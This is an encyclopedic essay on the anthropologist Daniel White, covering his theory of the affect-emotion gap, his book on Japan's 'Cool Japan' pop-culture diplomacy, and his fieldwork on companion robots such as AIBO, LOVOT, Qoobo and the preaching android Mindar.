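# Daniel White: anthropologist of Japan, affect and artificial intelligence

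## Daniel White's career and the study of affect

Daniel White is an American cultural anthropologist who studies how institutions and machines shape what people feel, mainly in Japan. White's early research, on government officials who promoted Japanese comics, animation and fashion abroad, became the 2022 book *Administering Affect*. For about the last ten years White has worked mostly on robots and "emotional AI", meaning technology that performs, recognises or records emotional states, much of it with the anthropologist Hirofumi Katsuno. Throughout, White has used ethnography, which involves spending long periods among a group of people, observing and interviewing them and joining in what they do.

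White's studies of ministries and of robots both concern affect, the anthropologists' word for what a body senses, whether or not anybody has a name for it. The ministry officials had noticed that people abroad got excited about manga and anime, and they wanted to turn that unfocused excitement into fondness for Japan as a country. An engineer who programs a robot to read a smile as happiness does something similar by attaching a named feeling to a bodily sign. White and the anthropologist Andrea De Antoni of Kyoto University compare the two cases in their encyclopedia entry *Affect* (2025). White made the same connection in an interview about the book, when Drew Kerr asked how the officials related to the newer work. White answered that the rise of emotional AI shows that "anthropologists are not the only ones doing things with affect".

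### Education and posts

White received a bachelor's degree from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2002, covering anthropology, religious studies and Japanese, then a master's degree in Japanese literature from the University of Hawaii in 2006 and a doctorate in anthropology from Rice University in Houston in 2011. The doctoral dissertation, *The Affect-Emotion Gap*, examined the officials' cultural diplomacy, their attempts to market Japan's image as a brand, and their faith in "soft power", the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for a country's ability to get what it wants by attraction rather than force or payment. In 2012 White completed a second master's degree, in international relations, at Waseda University in Tokyo. This was a sensible addition because the officials had taken their key idea from that field.

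From 2012 to 2017 White taught at Hosei University in Tokyo, first as assistant professor and from 2015 as associate professor. The talks and publications listed in *Daniel White*, a Free University Berlin staff profile, show his wide-ranging interest in feeling during those years. He wrote about tears on Japanese television and melancholy in the novels of Murakami Haruki, and in 2016 gave a paper on the Ironman triathlon in Japan as a way of training for fieldwork. His listed talks on emotional machines begin in 2017, the year he moved to Germany.

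White's German post, which ran until December 2020, was as a senior researcher in the Institute of Japanese Studies at Freie Universität Berlin. In 2019 White gave the affiliation as the university's Graduate School of East Asian Studies. The university was also home to Affective Societies, a research centre on the part that feeling plays in social and political life. White's staff profile lists no post there, and the documented link is a shared idea, the "affective arrangement". The philosopher Jan Slaby, who edited the handbook *Affective Societies* with Christian von Scheve, had developed the idea with colleagues. It refers to a combination of people, objects and surroundings that brings certain feelings about, often before anyone has put them into words. A football stadium is one example. White spoke in Berlin in 2018 at an event with "affective arrangements" in its title. In a later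 exchange with Kerr, White credited Slaby's group with the phrase and used it for the mix of history, culture and technology that conditions political feeling in a given country.

In October 2020, two months before the Berlin post ended, Max Cam (2020), a Cambridge centre for research on ethics, economy and social change, welcomed White as an affiliate and as a visiting scholar in the University of Cambridge's Department of Social Anthropology. By then White was running Model Emotion, a project that brings anthropologists together with psychologists, computer scientists and robotics engineers to trace how theories of emotion are built into machines. The department's report for 2021 records that White joined as a senior research associate to continue that work. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropological research, awarded White a writing fellowship that October.

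White may no longer hold the Cambridge post. Oxford Internet Institute's *Modelling Emotion*, the announcement of a talk in March 2026, listed White as a senior research associate. But the department's directory at the University of Cambridge had no entry for White that month, and University of Cambridge's *People*, the newer version of the list, had none in July. The announcement may have repeated an old job title in an updated biography, or White may have a post elsewhere in the university. The biography is recent, since it describes community work on human and environmental wellbeing in Japan and Hawaiʻi.

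White's looser tie to Cambridge, an associate fellowship at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, is better supported. AbeBooks' page for *Affect as Cultural Critique*, an essay collection he co-edited in 2026, gives him this title, and he was already using it in the encyclopedia entry of February 2025. The centre opened in 2016 and studies the nature, ethics and effects of artificial intelligence. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, it draws on fields from machine learning to history and design, and its topics include the transparency of algorithms, automated warfare and machine consciousness. Associate fellows are not part of its core staff, and the centre describes them as a worldwide network of collaborators, so the title suggests a working relationship and probably not a job.

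### Affect, emotion and the gap between them

All of White's work rests on a distinction between emotion and affect. An emotion, in this usage, is a feeling that a language and a culture recognise and name, such as anger or *hygge*, the Danish and Norwegian word for a kind of cosiness. Affect is a bodily sensation, or a shift in its intensity, which may or may not become a feeling that people can name. It can be sharp and distinct to the person who has it even when no word fits.

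One of White and De Antoni's everyday examples is the relief of tasting a familiar home-cooked dish after months away. Suppose a student returns from a long stay abroad and, at the first spoonful of a parent's soup, breathes out and drops their shoulders. This response is affect, and it can come before any thought. When someone at the table asks what the matter is, the student says, "I suppose I was homesick." The feeling is now an emotion, with a name everyone present knows and a small story about being away, missing home and returning.

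White uses the term "affect-emotion gap" for the gap between the response in the student's shoulders and the word the student chooses for it. "Homesick" describes only part of what happened, since the student may also have been tired, or guilty about not having called. "Nostalgic" would have given the same spoonful a different meaning. Once the student has settled on "homesick", the next bowl may well taste of homesickness, so the word also affects the body.

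In 2017 White guest-edited a collection of essays on affect for the journal *Cultural Anthropology*. In its introduction he argued that naming an emotion never fully accounts for a sensation, and describing a sensation never fully accounts for an emotion. People can therefore always propose new methods for closing the gap, and whoever owns a method that others accept gains influence over what people are said to feel. A soup company makes use of this gap when it prints "the taste of home" on its tins, as does a government that wants enthusiasm for cartoons to count as affection for the nation.

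White took his examples from business. In early 2016 Apple had bought Emotient, a start-up whose software interpreted emotions from facial expressions. The Japanese company SoftBank was selling Pepper, a humanoid robot that was supposed to understand its owner's feelings by comparing a smile or a raised voice with thousands of others in a shared online database. A third firm, Affectiva, offered to find out how voters had reacted to a presidential debate from their blood flow and heart rate, without asking for their opinions. White conceded that these were anecdotes. They are good evidence that by 2016 companies saw a way to make money from the gap, but they don't show that the readings were accurate.

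The idea that the body may react before a person feels an emotion goes back at least to 1884, when the psychologist William James argued that a person who sees a bear feels afraid because they sense their body running, rather than running because they are afraid. Most recent writing on affect takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Brian Massumi, who reworked ideas from Spinoza and Gilles Deleuze. For Massumi, affect is intensity passing through and between bodies, and emotion is that intensity once it has been expressed in language and identified as a person's own. White's approach does not depend on James's order of events. According to the 2025 entry, theorists dispute whether affect comes before, with or after the recognition of an emotion.

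Anthropologists had their own reasons for wanting the term "affect", which was meant to cover what earlier studies of emotion had left out. In the 1970s and 1980s, they studied emotion chiefly through words that are hard to translate. Catherine Lutz, working on the Micronesian atoll of Ifaluk, wrote about *song*, a justified anger, and *fago*, a feeling close to loneliness and sadness. Such studies seriously weakened the assumption that people everywhere have the same emotions. But they also tied the subject to vocabulary, and critics complained that they explained little about bodily intensity that exceeds or confuses the available words.

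### Can anyone separate feeling from language?

Many scholars doubt that the distinction holds, and the soup example shows why. The student's shoulders drop because of years spent at that table. A guest tasting the same soup for the first time might think it needed salt. Family, place and habit had shaped the student's sensation before anyone said "homesick", so it is hard to see how it came from outside culture and meaning. Ruth Leys, a historian of science, has pressed this objection hardest, arguing that a theory that makes affect independent of ideas and beliefs brings back an old biological view of feeling under a new name.

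Sara Ahmed, a feminist theorist, made the related point that even pain has a history. White and De Antoni describe her reading of an Australian government report on the removal of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children from their families. The report contains painful testimony and a call for white Australians to acknowledge national shame, though not necessarily to feel personal guilt. Ahmed argues that the text can hurt Indigenous readers while letting white readers leave themselves out of the story. She concludes that "sensations are mediated, however immediately they seem to impress upon us". Her evidence is the report's wording rather than observation of its readers, but her argument needs little more, since it only has to be plausible that the same page affects people differently because of what happened to their families.

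Newell (2017), an anthropologist in Brussels, objected that affect and signs are so entwined that neither makes sense without the other. The article opens with the short looping clips that people send each other as reactions online. Such a clip is a sign, which users look up under words like "angry", and it also gives a small jolt. White published a comment on the article under the title "Critique in the Gap". Beatty (2019) approached affect from the study of emotion through narrative, in a chapter called *Affect* with the subtitle "A Wrong Turn?". White and De Antoni cite Beatty for the complaint that writing on affect can drift away from the people it is about. The practical worry behind this complaint is that an ethnographer, whose job is to describe, has very little to report if affect is whatever escapes description.

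White and De Antoni concede that social life shapes affect at every level. They add that the theorists under attack mostly thought so too, quoting Massumi's statement that the field from which feeling emerges is "open-endedly social". They defend the narrower claim that having "affect" as a separate word helps a researcher notice when sensation changes by itself or doesn't fit the approved vocabulary. One of their cases is the training of perfumers in France. Trainees work through a kit of pure fragrances, starting with strong contrasts and moving to slight ones, until they can tell apart smells that used to seem identical. The training is entirely social, but it changes their sense of smell. Another case concerns ascetics in the Sindh province of Pakistan, some of whom describe an intimacy with Muslim saints. The feeling comes from a shared culture, but while other devotees admire it, religious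 and political authorities find it troubling.

This is a reasonable defence of the word "affect", though a critic could accept every example and still say "sensation" or "feeling" instead. Lutz has argued for using "affect" and "emotion" interchangeably. The disagreement is friendly enough that White and Lutz wrote a piece together for the 2026 collection.

White's more distinctive reply is to ask who draws the gap, by what method and for what purpose, rather than whether it exists in nature. On this view the gap is a product of particular ways of making knowledge, and it will look different in a ministry, a robotics laboratory and a seminar on Massumi. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of engineers in the United States who work on music recommendation. They assume that a song's appeal can be turned into a number, and in doing so they separate the private experience of liking a song,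 which they leave alone, from a "preference", which they can compute. For an ethnographer, it hardly matters whether this is a good theory of musical taste, because the engineers act on it and a fieldworker can observe them doing so.

This makes the argument much stronger when White is describing other people's theories, but it helps less when White reports what the people themselves felt. White worked alongside the cultural officials for several months, and told Kerr that their reasoning about soft power seemed far less consistent than the urgency and anxiety behind it. That was how affect came to look like the driver of policy. But "anxiety" is an emotion word. By choosing it, White crossed the gap on the officials' behalf, much as the student did with "homesick", and a different observer in the same offices might have chosen "ambition". Only the details of the fieldwork can show which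 word fits better.

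## Administering Affect: how officials' anxiety shaped Japan's pop-culture policy

White did the fieldwork for *Administering Affect* over sixteen months between 2009 and 2011, in several of the agencies that present Japanese culture abroad. He interviewed officials, sat in on government committee meetings and interned at the Japan Foundation, a public body that runs much of the country's cultural diplomacy. Most of the cases come from the Foundation and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, with others from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the public broadcaster NHK.

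White wanted to know how the worlds that officials manage come to be felt in other people's bodies. He starts from the American philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that a public forms around troubles its members feel but do not yet understand. Dewey hoped artists would put those troubles into words. White argues in *Administering Affect* that civil servants often do it instead, which is surprising given their reputation. The sociologist Max Weber thought modern bureaucracy worked by calculable rules and "without regard for persons", and the anthropologist Michael Herzfeld considered indifference its typical mood. White found the officials "incredibly sensitive", though mainly to signs that Japan was losing standing in the world.

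### From stagnation to soft power

Japan's economy had stagnated since its asset bubble collapsed in the early 1990s. Forecasters expected China's economy to overtake Japan's, which it did in late 2010, and South Korea was becoming a formidable competitor with its own popular music and television dramas. The officials took these changes personally. The anthropologist Michael Berman's *Review of Administering Affect* (2024) highlights White's explanation that they thought of relations between countries as relations between people, so a neighbour's success could feel like a colleague's promotion. White also uses the term "obligatory nationalism" for the way office routines that tie employees to their work also tie them to caring for the nation.

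The officials saw soft power as a remedy. Joseph Nye had developed the idea in response to 1980s fears of American decline, so it suited a country with similar fears. Japanese politicians and officials widely cited his 2004 claim that Japan had more potential soft-power resources than any other Asian country. In 2006 the foreign ministry formally adopted "pop-culture diplomacy". It later founded an international manga prize and made Doraemon, a robot cat from a much-loved manga, an honorary ambassador. Japan also took up nation branding, marketing itself much as a company markets a product, under the slogan "Cool Japan".

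White calls the resulting picture of a cool, cute nation "Pop-Culture Japan". Its advocates in government were mostly older men, while the people in its publicity were more often young women. He argues that it turned the officials' worry about the present into hope for the future. When the results they hoped for didn't come, they grew more worried and saw a need for more policy. The images also reached people in Japan, and made some of them uneasy about a national culture that seemed so commercial and gendered, and that seemed to celebrate Japan's past dominance in Asia.

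White thinks feeling was behind the policy mainly because the officials' enthusiasm went well beyond their evidence, a mismatch he calls the "soft power contradiction". They had no agreed definition of soft power and no good way to measure it, a serious problem for agencies that have to justify their budgets. An exchange programme might not show results for ten or twenty years, until its former students held senior jobs. Chinese and South Korean readers could love manga and remain hostile to Tokyo over territory, or over Yasukuni, the shrine that commemorates Japan's war dead. Sales abroad were not encouraging either. White cites figures showing that anime exports earned 31 billion yen in 2005 and less than 20 billion in 2015, although much of that period came after 2009 and can't count against the officials' judgement that year.

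### Whose feelings were the officials handling?

In an interview with Drew Kerr, White distinguishes "administering affect" from managing feeling. He describes managing feeling as familiar propaganda, in which a government tries to control other people's emotions, whereas administering affect includes the officials' own feelings. Foreign fans were the stated target, but White thinks the officials were also trying to ease their own insecurity, and that this was the more direct motive. In a short blog post, *Daniel White's "Administering Affect"*, White (2022) says the officials also tried to use foreign fans' good feelings to change bad feelings in Japan.

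The makers of the NHK television programme *Cool Japan*, for example, invited foreigners, usually English speakers, to tell viewers how cool various aspects of Japanese life were, including office workers, sleeping and the rainy season. These topics probably interested few people abroad. The programme makes more sense as reassurance for people in Japan, who could watch outsiders admire things they themselves had thought ordinary.

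Nation branding also depends on the gap between a sensation and its name. A visitor who sits on a heated Japanese toilet seat may feel surprise, or only warmth. A presenter can then call this feeling "cool" and give Japan the credit. Berman uses White's term "gapping" for separating affect from emotion, and nation branding rejoins them to a country's advantage.

White's second tool is the feedback loop, in which a feeling and the talk about it shape each other. One example is *kawaii*, the Japanese word for cute. Fans say they simply feel it, and many greet a cute object with a long, high-pitched "kawaiiii" before they have had time to think. But manga publishers, toy makers and fashion influencers constantly work to shape what counts as cute, and they adjust to what fans like. By the time the foreign ministry took an interest, companies and fans had been influencing each other's ideas of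 cuteness for decades.

The third, transduction, is an engineering term for converting one form of energy into another, as a microphone turns sound into electric current. White uses it to describe how bodily unease turns into public language, and public language back into bodily feeling. In January 2011, for example, NHK announced months of coverage of a national malaise it called "The Japan Syndrome", a name borrowed from an article in *The Economist* two months earlier. A viewer worried about a short-term contract and another worried about an ageing parent could now both see themselves as suffering from the same national illness. White argues that officials and broadcasters combined many different insecurities into one story this way. The announcement is good evidence of NHK's diagnosis, but not of how many viewers accepted it.

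### The Ambassadors of Cute

On 12 March 2009 a foreign ministry spokesman reported on a symposium about peace and security in Sudan, then introduced three *kawaii* ambassadors, or Ambassadors of Cute. Aoki Misako, a 27-year-old nurse and part-time model, wore the frilled, doll-like dress of Lolita fashion. Kimura Yū, also 27, represented the styles of Harajuku, a Tokyo shopping district popular with teenagers. Fujioka Shizuka, an actress, wore a school uniform although she had left school. White gives her age as 21, but *Japan picks 'schoolgirl' among cute ambassadors* (2009), an agency report in China Daily, gives it as 19. The report adds that she felt she had missed out because her own school's uniform was ugly.

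Two men who organised the scheme joined them, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript *Press Conference, 12 March 2009* (2009). Nakagawa Tsutomu ran the ministry's cultural exchange division, and Sakurai Takamasa, an expert on anime, advised it. Sakurai had spent the previous year touring events abroad, including one in Paris that drew 100,000 people. Young people there had dressed much like the three women and told him they wanted to meet the leaders of these fashions. The ministry planned to send the ambassadors to a festival in Bangkok that month and to Paris in July.

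The ministry's Public Diplomacy Department was responsible for promoting Lolita fashion as well as building goodwill among Iraqis, and it hoped that one kind of liking for Japan would strengthen the other. One official in the department, who had come from a posting in Iraq, told White that Iraqis admired Japan's postwar recovery and wanted to learn from it as they rebuilt. White prints this remark below a photograph of the ambassadors.

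The scheme met criticism from the start. The department's head told White that a female member of parliament had worried how people abroad would understand a young woman in a very short skirt. His defence was that "it is only one girl who shows her legs". Some women working on cultural policy thought the government relied too heavily on cute young women to represent the country, and a university teacher who advised on policy questioned whose Japan this was. Phil Deans, a professor of international relations in Tokyo, told reporters he was not yet convinced that the world's second largest economy could base its diplomacy on such a strategy. According to MediaCommons' *The Ambassadors of Cute*, Japanese critics feared that cuteness made the country look childish, and foreign reporters were likely to treat the launch as another story about "bizarre Japan".

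The anthropologist Laura Miller (2011), in *Cute Masquerade and the Pimping of Japan*, complained that Cool Japan marginalized women's creativity. Women had done much to create these styles, but the person who mainly explained their appeal at the press conference was a man. White shares much of this criticism, but in the interview with Kerr he calls the ambassadors "three young girls", although two of them were 27.

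Aoki described the clothes very differently. She said she would never give up Lolita fashion, and called it "combative clothing" (*sentōfuku*, a word for battle dress) that can save a person from a "negative self". In Kerr and White's interview, White takes this as a sign that the ambassadors could still decide what their style meant. He connects it with a longer history of young women in Japan using girlish fashion to refuse the roles of obedient daughter and devoted wife and mother.

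Aoki's later career supports this reading. At the ministry in 2009 she said she hoped other countries would come to like Japan. Sakurai, in *Aspirations of the Charismatic Face of Lolita Fashion*, reports that she went on to lead a Japan Lolita Association, visited fans in 14 countries and spoke of uniting the world through Lolita fashion. Her ambition no longer included getting people to like Japan. However, Sakurai had produced the original scheme and presents her career as its success. Aoki was also the scheme's star, so her confidence is a poor guide to what Kimura and Fujioka thought of the job.

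White helped translate a press note for one of the ambassadors' events, which meant agreeing on wording with people whose faith in soft power he did not share. He told Kerr that some of his anthropology had gone into the note and some of the government's thinking into his book. Key informants also read parts of the manuscript and asked for changes. These exchanges brought him closer to the work than most researchers get, but also gave the officials some influence over how he described them.

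### Did anxiety cause the policy?

Long observation is probably the best way to find out whether officials were anxious, because civil servants rarely write down that they are afraid of being overtaken. *Cultural Exchange*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the public explanation that manga and anime are popular with young people around the world, and that an advisory council reported on the subject in February 2008. A researcher who spends months in officials' offices can hear urgency that they leave out of their reports, and White has good evidence that many of them felt it.

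It is harder to show that this anxiety produced the policy. The ministry had adopted pop-culture diplomacy in 2006, about three years before White's fieldwork began, so he could observe what kept the policy going but had to reconstruct how it started. There are simpler explanations for its origin. Asō Tarō, who launched the manga prize as foreign minister, was a manga fan. Sakurai said he was responding to demand from young people abroad. The official back from Iraq sounded proud of Japan's reputation. White can answer that pride and anxiety often go together, since people who care about being admired also fear losing that admiration. This is plausible, but if pride counts as evidence of anxiety, very little could count as evidence against his explanation.

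White notes that China, South Korea and India were all pursuing soft power while their standing was rising, so fear of decline can't be necessary for such a policy. It may still explain why the Japanese version was so urgent and so odd.

The political scientist Alexander Bukh (2014), in *Revisiting Japan's Cultural Diplomacy*, offers a rival account in which Japan's place in the world shaped its idea of itself, and that idea limited what its diplomats could do with culture. Bukh traces Japan's cultural diplomacy back to 1872, when the government set up a bureau for international exhibitions. The Japan Foundation dates from the early 1970s, when the economy was a success, but its founders still worried about American commitment to Japan and resentment in Southeast Asia. This suggests that concern about Japan's standing is fairly constant, so it cannot explain why officials turned to pop culture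 when they did.

Bukh's account also suggests another explanation for the soft power contradiction, on which much of White's case rests. Postwar Japan wanted to look like a normal liberal democracy, so the Foundation chose not to define what Japanese culture was or what values it stood for. On this view, the muddled reasoning White heard in 2009 may have been decades old, and officials could have inherited it without being anxious. White's argument would then rest mostly on the urgency he observed.

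Berman questions White's choice of anxieties. He finds White's account of how anxiety ties officials to the nation compelling, but thinks the book relies too heavily on what officials interested in pop culture said. Memories of Japanese imperial violence might also make the country's representatives anxious, as might the atomic bombings, which are recalled in anime full of destruction. Officials promoting a cheerful image of Japan had good reason not to mention either. Other reviewers were warmer. White's publisher quotes M. D. Ericson in *CHOICE*, a review magazine for academic libraries, praising his "extraordinary access", and John Ostermiller in *Pacific Affairs* praising the lesson that scholars should not be beholden to dominant groups and their stories. These two compliments are in tension because the officials who gave White access were a dominant group.

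A better test would compare officials with one another. If anxiety drove the policy, the most anxious officials should have been the keenest on it. White found that some officials accepted that branding a nation might not build soft power but were happy just to make Japanese culture more visible. Others hoped pop culture would lead to real understanding between countries, and a few thought the government should not be concerned with soft power. These sceptics had read the same news about China as everyone else. White's case would be stronger if they were less anxious than their colleagues, and weaker if they were equally anxious but drew a different conclusion.

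The last step of the argument, from officials to the public, has the least support because White did his fieldwork mainly with officials. He follows their ideas into news media, universities and the arts, and ends with the novelist Murakami Haruki and a mood White calls "melancholic belonging", a detached way of living with a national identity that one can't quite embrace. Artists and academics can describe their feelings well, but they may not feel as most of the public does.

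White expects the officials who believe most strongly in soft power to count *Administering Affect* itself as an example of it, because it has Japanese pop art on the cover and an American academic as its author. These officials count any display of Japanese pop culture abroad as soft power. This may also help explain why the policy has survived so much criticism, since officials defending next year's budget can cite even a book attacking soft power as evidence of success.

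## Fieldwork with Hirofumi Katsuno on companion robots

White studies companion robots with Hirofumi Katsuno, who teaches media and communications at Doshisha University in Kyoto and had published on Japanese robot builders by 2011. Companion robots are sold to provide company or comfort rather than to do chores. White's study of cultural policy dealt mostly with officials who hoped to influence other people's emotions. In his robot research, he has also spent time with people who respond emotionally to the robots, including owners, fans and priests as well as engineers and marketers.

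White and Katsuno were working together by August 2018, when both spoke about robots on the SAPIENS podcast *Is Robot Empathy a Trap?* Their joint project, Model Emotion, had a website by 2019. White writes in Anthropology News that its question is whether building emotion into machines changes how people express emotion in general. They don't seem to divide the work strictly. White went to a robot funeral and a fan meeting, Katsuno ran a workshop with students, they questioned priests together, and each has been first author on some of the resulting publications.

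### A funeral for 109 robot dogs

In April 2018 White visited a rural Buddhist temple where the priest, Ōi Bungen, was holding a memorial service for 109 AIBOs, the robot dogs that Sony introduced in 1999 and discontinued in 2006. In *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, White and Katsuno (2021) describe the robots lined up on a three-tiered altar covered in white linen, before a crowd of about fifty. Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra and walked along the rows with prayer beads to free the robots' spirits from their bodies. A small talking robot called Palro recited the closing sutra.

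Staff from a repair firm, A-FUN, then packed the dogs into boxes and took them away for parts. Sony had stopped repairing the old models, so a former employee, Norimatsu Nobuyuki, had set up A-FUN to repair them. His staff call a repair "surgery" and the robots that supply parts "organ donors". Some owners found it hard to give up a broken AIBO for parts, and Norimatsu asked Ōi, whom he had heard on local radio, to hold a service for the robots first. The services began in 2015, and Ōi holds one whenever about a hundred robots have accumulated. More A-FUN employees than owners attend. The ceremony therefore helps supply A-FUN with spare parts, although both men firmly deny that money is the reason for it.

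Ōi wrote the prayer. In it he covers cybernetics, dynamite and the structure of benzene, and declares that "there is no difference between inanimate and animate objects". As a student he had learned the Buddhist teaching that mountains, rivers and grasses have Buddha-nature, but had not understood it. He told White and Katsuno that AIBO had let him grasp it by feeling. When they pressed him on how a robot dog had done this, he smiled and answered "Divine mercy" in English.

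### How AIBO came to seem alive

AIBO's engineers wanted a robot that seemed alive and was fun. They gave it a model of emotions based on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that a few basic emotions show in the same facial expressions everywhere. They added software that learned from the robot's surroundings and its owner over four stages of growth, from infancy to adulthood, so that no two AIBOs would turn out quite the same.

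They also rewrote two of the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. They kept the ban on harm. AIBO's second law was to attend to and love its owners, and its third was to listen to their "sloppy talk" but sometimes say "nasty things" back. The change was clever because occasionally answering back makes the robot dog less predictable than a machine that always obeys, so it seems to have a mind of its own.

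The engineers were trying to create *seimeikan*, Japanese for "sense of life". The word refers both to the impression of life that engineers design into a robot and to what users feel in its presence. Fujimoto Yoshihide of Sony said in 2020 that this sense was the key to finding out what kind of robot could join a family. The original engineers had considered making AIBO die but decided this was a bad idea for an entertainment robot. White and Katsuno argue that owners added death anyway, as a fifth stage, because a funeral made sense of the care they had given.

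White and Katsuno think such attachments form because people learn with practice to sense life in a robot, and that makers and users train this ability together through amusement. If an owner laughs when AIBO does something unexpected and then tells other owners, they all become a little readier to treat the next surprise as a sign of personality, and Sony learns which surprises people enjoy. People usually explain the attachments in one of two other ways. Some attribute them to an ancient Japanese animism, the belief that spirits live in rivers, trees and objects, and roboticists in Japan often say this themselves. Others credit engineers with reproducing properties of life that anyone would recognise.

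Amusement lets people treat a robot as alive while knowing that it is a machine. Matsunaga, a media technology consultant and early buyer of companion robots, gave this reason for thinking that possessions have spirits: "it's because I want to think so".

This account fits the history of AIBO better than inherited belief does. Sony had aimed the robot at men in their thirties who liked gadgets, and was surprised when women in their fifties and older took to it as well. But the Japanese have held memorial services for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603, so tradition must have made a robot funeral easier to imagine. White and Katsuno reply that such services have always changed with the times, and that Ōi insists no other priest does one like his. Ōi's prayer, however, also credits a "sensibility particular to Japanese", a claim they reject even though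 they accept what he says about feeling. They may well be right, but a comparison with AIBO owners in other countries would be better evidence than Ōi's own feelings.

The training is also supposed to run in both directions, but there is little evidence that owners influenced Sony. Norimatsu told White and Katsuno that the services had contributed to Sony's decision to bring the dog back in 2018. They first report this as his view, but later state as fact that the ceremonies "played a pivotal role". They quote nobody at Sony who confirms it, and Norimatsu had an obvious reason to think his services mattered.

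### LOVOT and Qoobo

LOVOT is a furry robot on wheels, 43 centimetres tall, designed to seek and give affection. In CASTAC's *The Future of LOVOT* (2019), White describes meeting one at a gathering of fans. A woman he calls Aya poked its nose, then stroked its belly until its eyes closed. She thought one or two people in ten might eventually have relationships only with things like LOVOT, and saw this as their own choice.

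Groove X, the start-up that makes it, planned to charge about $2,700 per robot, plus $80 to $165 a month for care. Touch sensors and face recognition would let the company log who held the robot and for how long. Employees gave White the example of a son or daughter using an app to check whether an elderly parent had picked up the robot that day.

LOVOT also suggests that owners may not need their robots to be mortal. Its recorded experiences are stored online and can be moved into a new body, and Aya was delighted by the thought of a companion that never died. A former Sony employee told White that a 2018 aibo restored in this way would be more like a "clone". If many owners agree with Aya, owners of the earlier AIBO probably made the best of their robots' deaths rather than needing them to die, and a robot can have a strong sense of life without being mortal.

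In *Haptic Creatures*, Katsuno and White (2022) group LOVOT with other robots that comfort people mainly by touch and movement, without trying to imitate human emotion. The simplest is Qoobo, a furry cushion with a cat's tail and no head. Its sensors register how hard and fast someone strokes it, and the tail moves to match.

In June 2019 Katsuno showed Qoobo to twenty people at a workshop at his university, none of whom had seen one before. Three of them took one home for a week and then gave interviews. Ichikawa Hikari, a 21-year-old student who missed her family's cat, began tossing the cushion from side to side as she used to with the cat. Within days she noticed that it was never warm, never came to her and was "too obedient". But when the tail brushed her arm unexpectedly, she remembered exactly what contact with the cat had been like.

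Gotō Kaori, also 21, had allergies and had never kept a pet apart from goldfish. Her mother saw the headless cushion over Skype and called it creepy. Kaori was happy just to find its hair on her T-shirt. After a week she decided that Qoobo couldn't replace a pet, but she kept it for about three months and reached for it when she lost at a video game. When she was lonely, she had sometimes talked to Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, but a wrong answer reminded her that it was a program. Qoobo always responded with its tail, so it couldn't say the wrong thing.

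Kaori's comparison is the most valuable finding in the study because it explains how a much simpler machine can be more comforting. But it comes from one person, and Katsuno and White chose these two students because their stories were especially evocative. Nobody compared Qoobo with an ordinary cushion, or with a Qoobo whose tail was switched off. People in the robot industry also talk of a "three-month barrier", when owners tend to lose interest, and a week's trial is too short to show who would get past it.

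### The android bodhisattva

In March 2019 Kodaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, unveiled a preaching android called Mindar. White and Katsuno wrote an article about it in the *Journal of the Royal Anthropological Institute*. According to Baffelli's *The Android and the Fax* (2021), the temple developed Mindar with the roboticist Ishiguro Hiroshi and presents it as a manifestation of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. A bodhisattva is a being who helps others towards enlightenment. Mindar gives sermons on the Heart Sutra, a short text about emptiness.

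The head monk, Gotō Tenshō, told White and Katsuno that he had first wanted to recreate the historical Buddha with machine learning, but engineers at Google and Microsoft said this was not yet possible. He considered an android the natural successor to Buddhist statues, which he thought his religion had failed to update for two thousand years. He and his colleagues liked to say, usually with a chuckle, that nothing could express Buddhist teaching better than a robot with no attachment to its body.

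Baffelli reports that some visitors to Kodaiji cried during the android's sermons, while others thought it inappropriate for a robot to preach in a temple. The temple's account mentions priests who expressed "extreme displeasure" and members of the public who accused the temple of laziness. Almost everyone White and Katsuno quote in their 2021 article is amused by robots. The critics lived in the same country and had heard of the same android, so a theory that amusement trains people to sense life in machines also needs to explain why some people are never amused.

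### Can a researcher's feeling count as evidence?

White and Katsuno's early conversations with the priests were awkward. The two anthropologists kept interrupting to sort out contradictions, such as whether Ōi meant Buddha-nature or consciousness, while the priests laughed and enjoyed them. After talking with the priests for many hours over a year, White and Katsuno learned to relax and enjoy the contradictions too. They write that they only then saw that, for many robot fans, the question of whether AIBO is alive is a game that does not need an answer.

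They call this approach "affect as method". A researcher notices their own feelings in the field, lets the people they are studying change those feelings, and treats the change as evidence of what those people's practices do. White had previously studied affect in other people, and here he also uses his own.

In the 2018 podcast, White described unpacking Pepper, SoftBank's humanoid robot, which slumped over as he lifted it from the box. He held it for a moment and was surprised by "almost sort of parental feelings". Jen Shannon, one of the hosts, had reacted differently to a Pepper she met in a hotel lobby. She picked a folk dance from the screen on its chest, but mostly noticed its joints clacking and felt only that it was "kind of weird".

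A reader can compare the circumstances of White's and Shannon's reactions, though nobody can check whether White really felt parental. White was holding a limp body that seemed to need help, while Shannon was watching a noisy dance. Pepper was also switched off when White reacted, which suggests that its shape and weight prompted the feeling more than its emotion-reading software did. A researcher's feeling, used this way, is a good source of hypotheses, but testing them requires studying more people and varying the robot.

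In *Love X Robot*, a 2021 conference abstract, White proposed one safeguard, which is to record moments when the anthropologist and the engineers do not feel the same. This is important because a researcher who reported only shared feelings would find agreement everywhere. LOVOT's engineers, for example, try out dozens of versions of its eyes, voice and body on themselves until most of the staff find it endearing. An anthropologist who is unmoved by the winning version has learned something about whose taste the robot reflects.

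Gray's Stanford master's thesis, *Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (2026), provides another check on these findings. Gray used affect as method in Japan in 2025. One interviewee, an older man who lives with a LOVOT called Sakura, said he feels that it has a heart and also knows that a computer created that heart. White and Katsuno describe the same double attitude. But Gray learned the method from White's work and thanks him for his encouragement, and the man is an ambassador for a scheme that encourages shops to admit robots. He bought Sakura during the isolation of the pandemic, worried that he would not be able to go on loving a robot, and gradually became attached. He said little about amusement, and loneliness and habit seem to explain his attachment better than play does.

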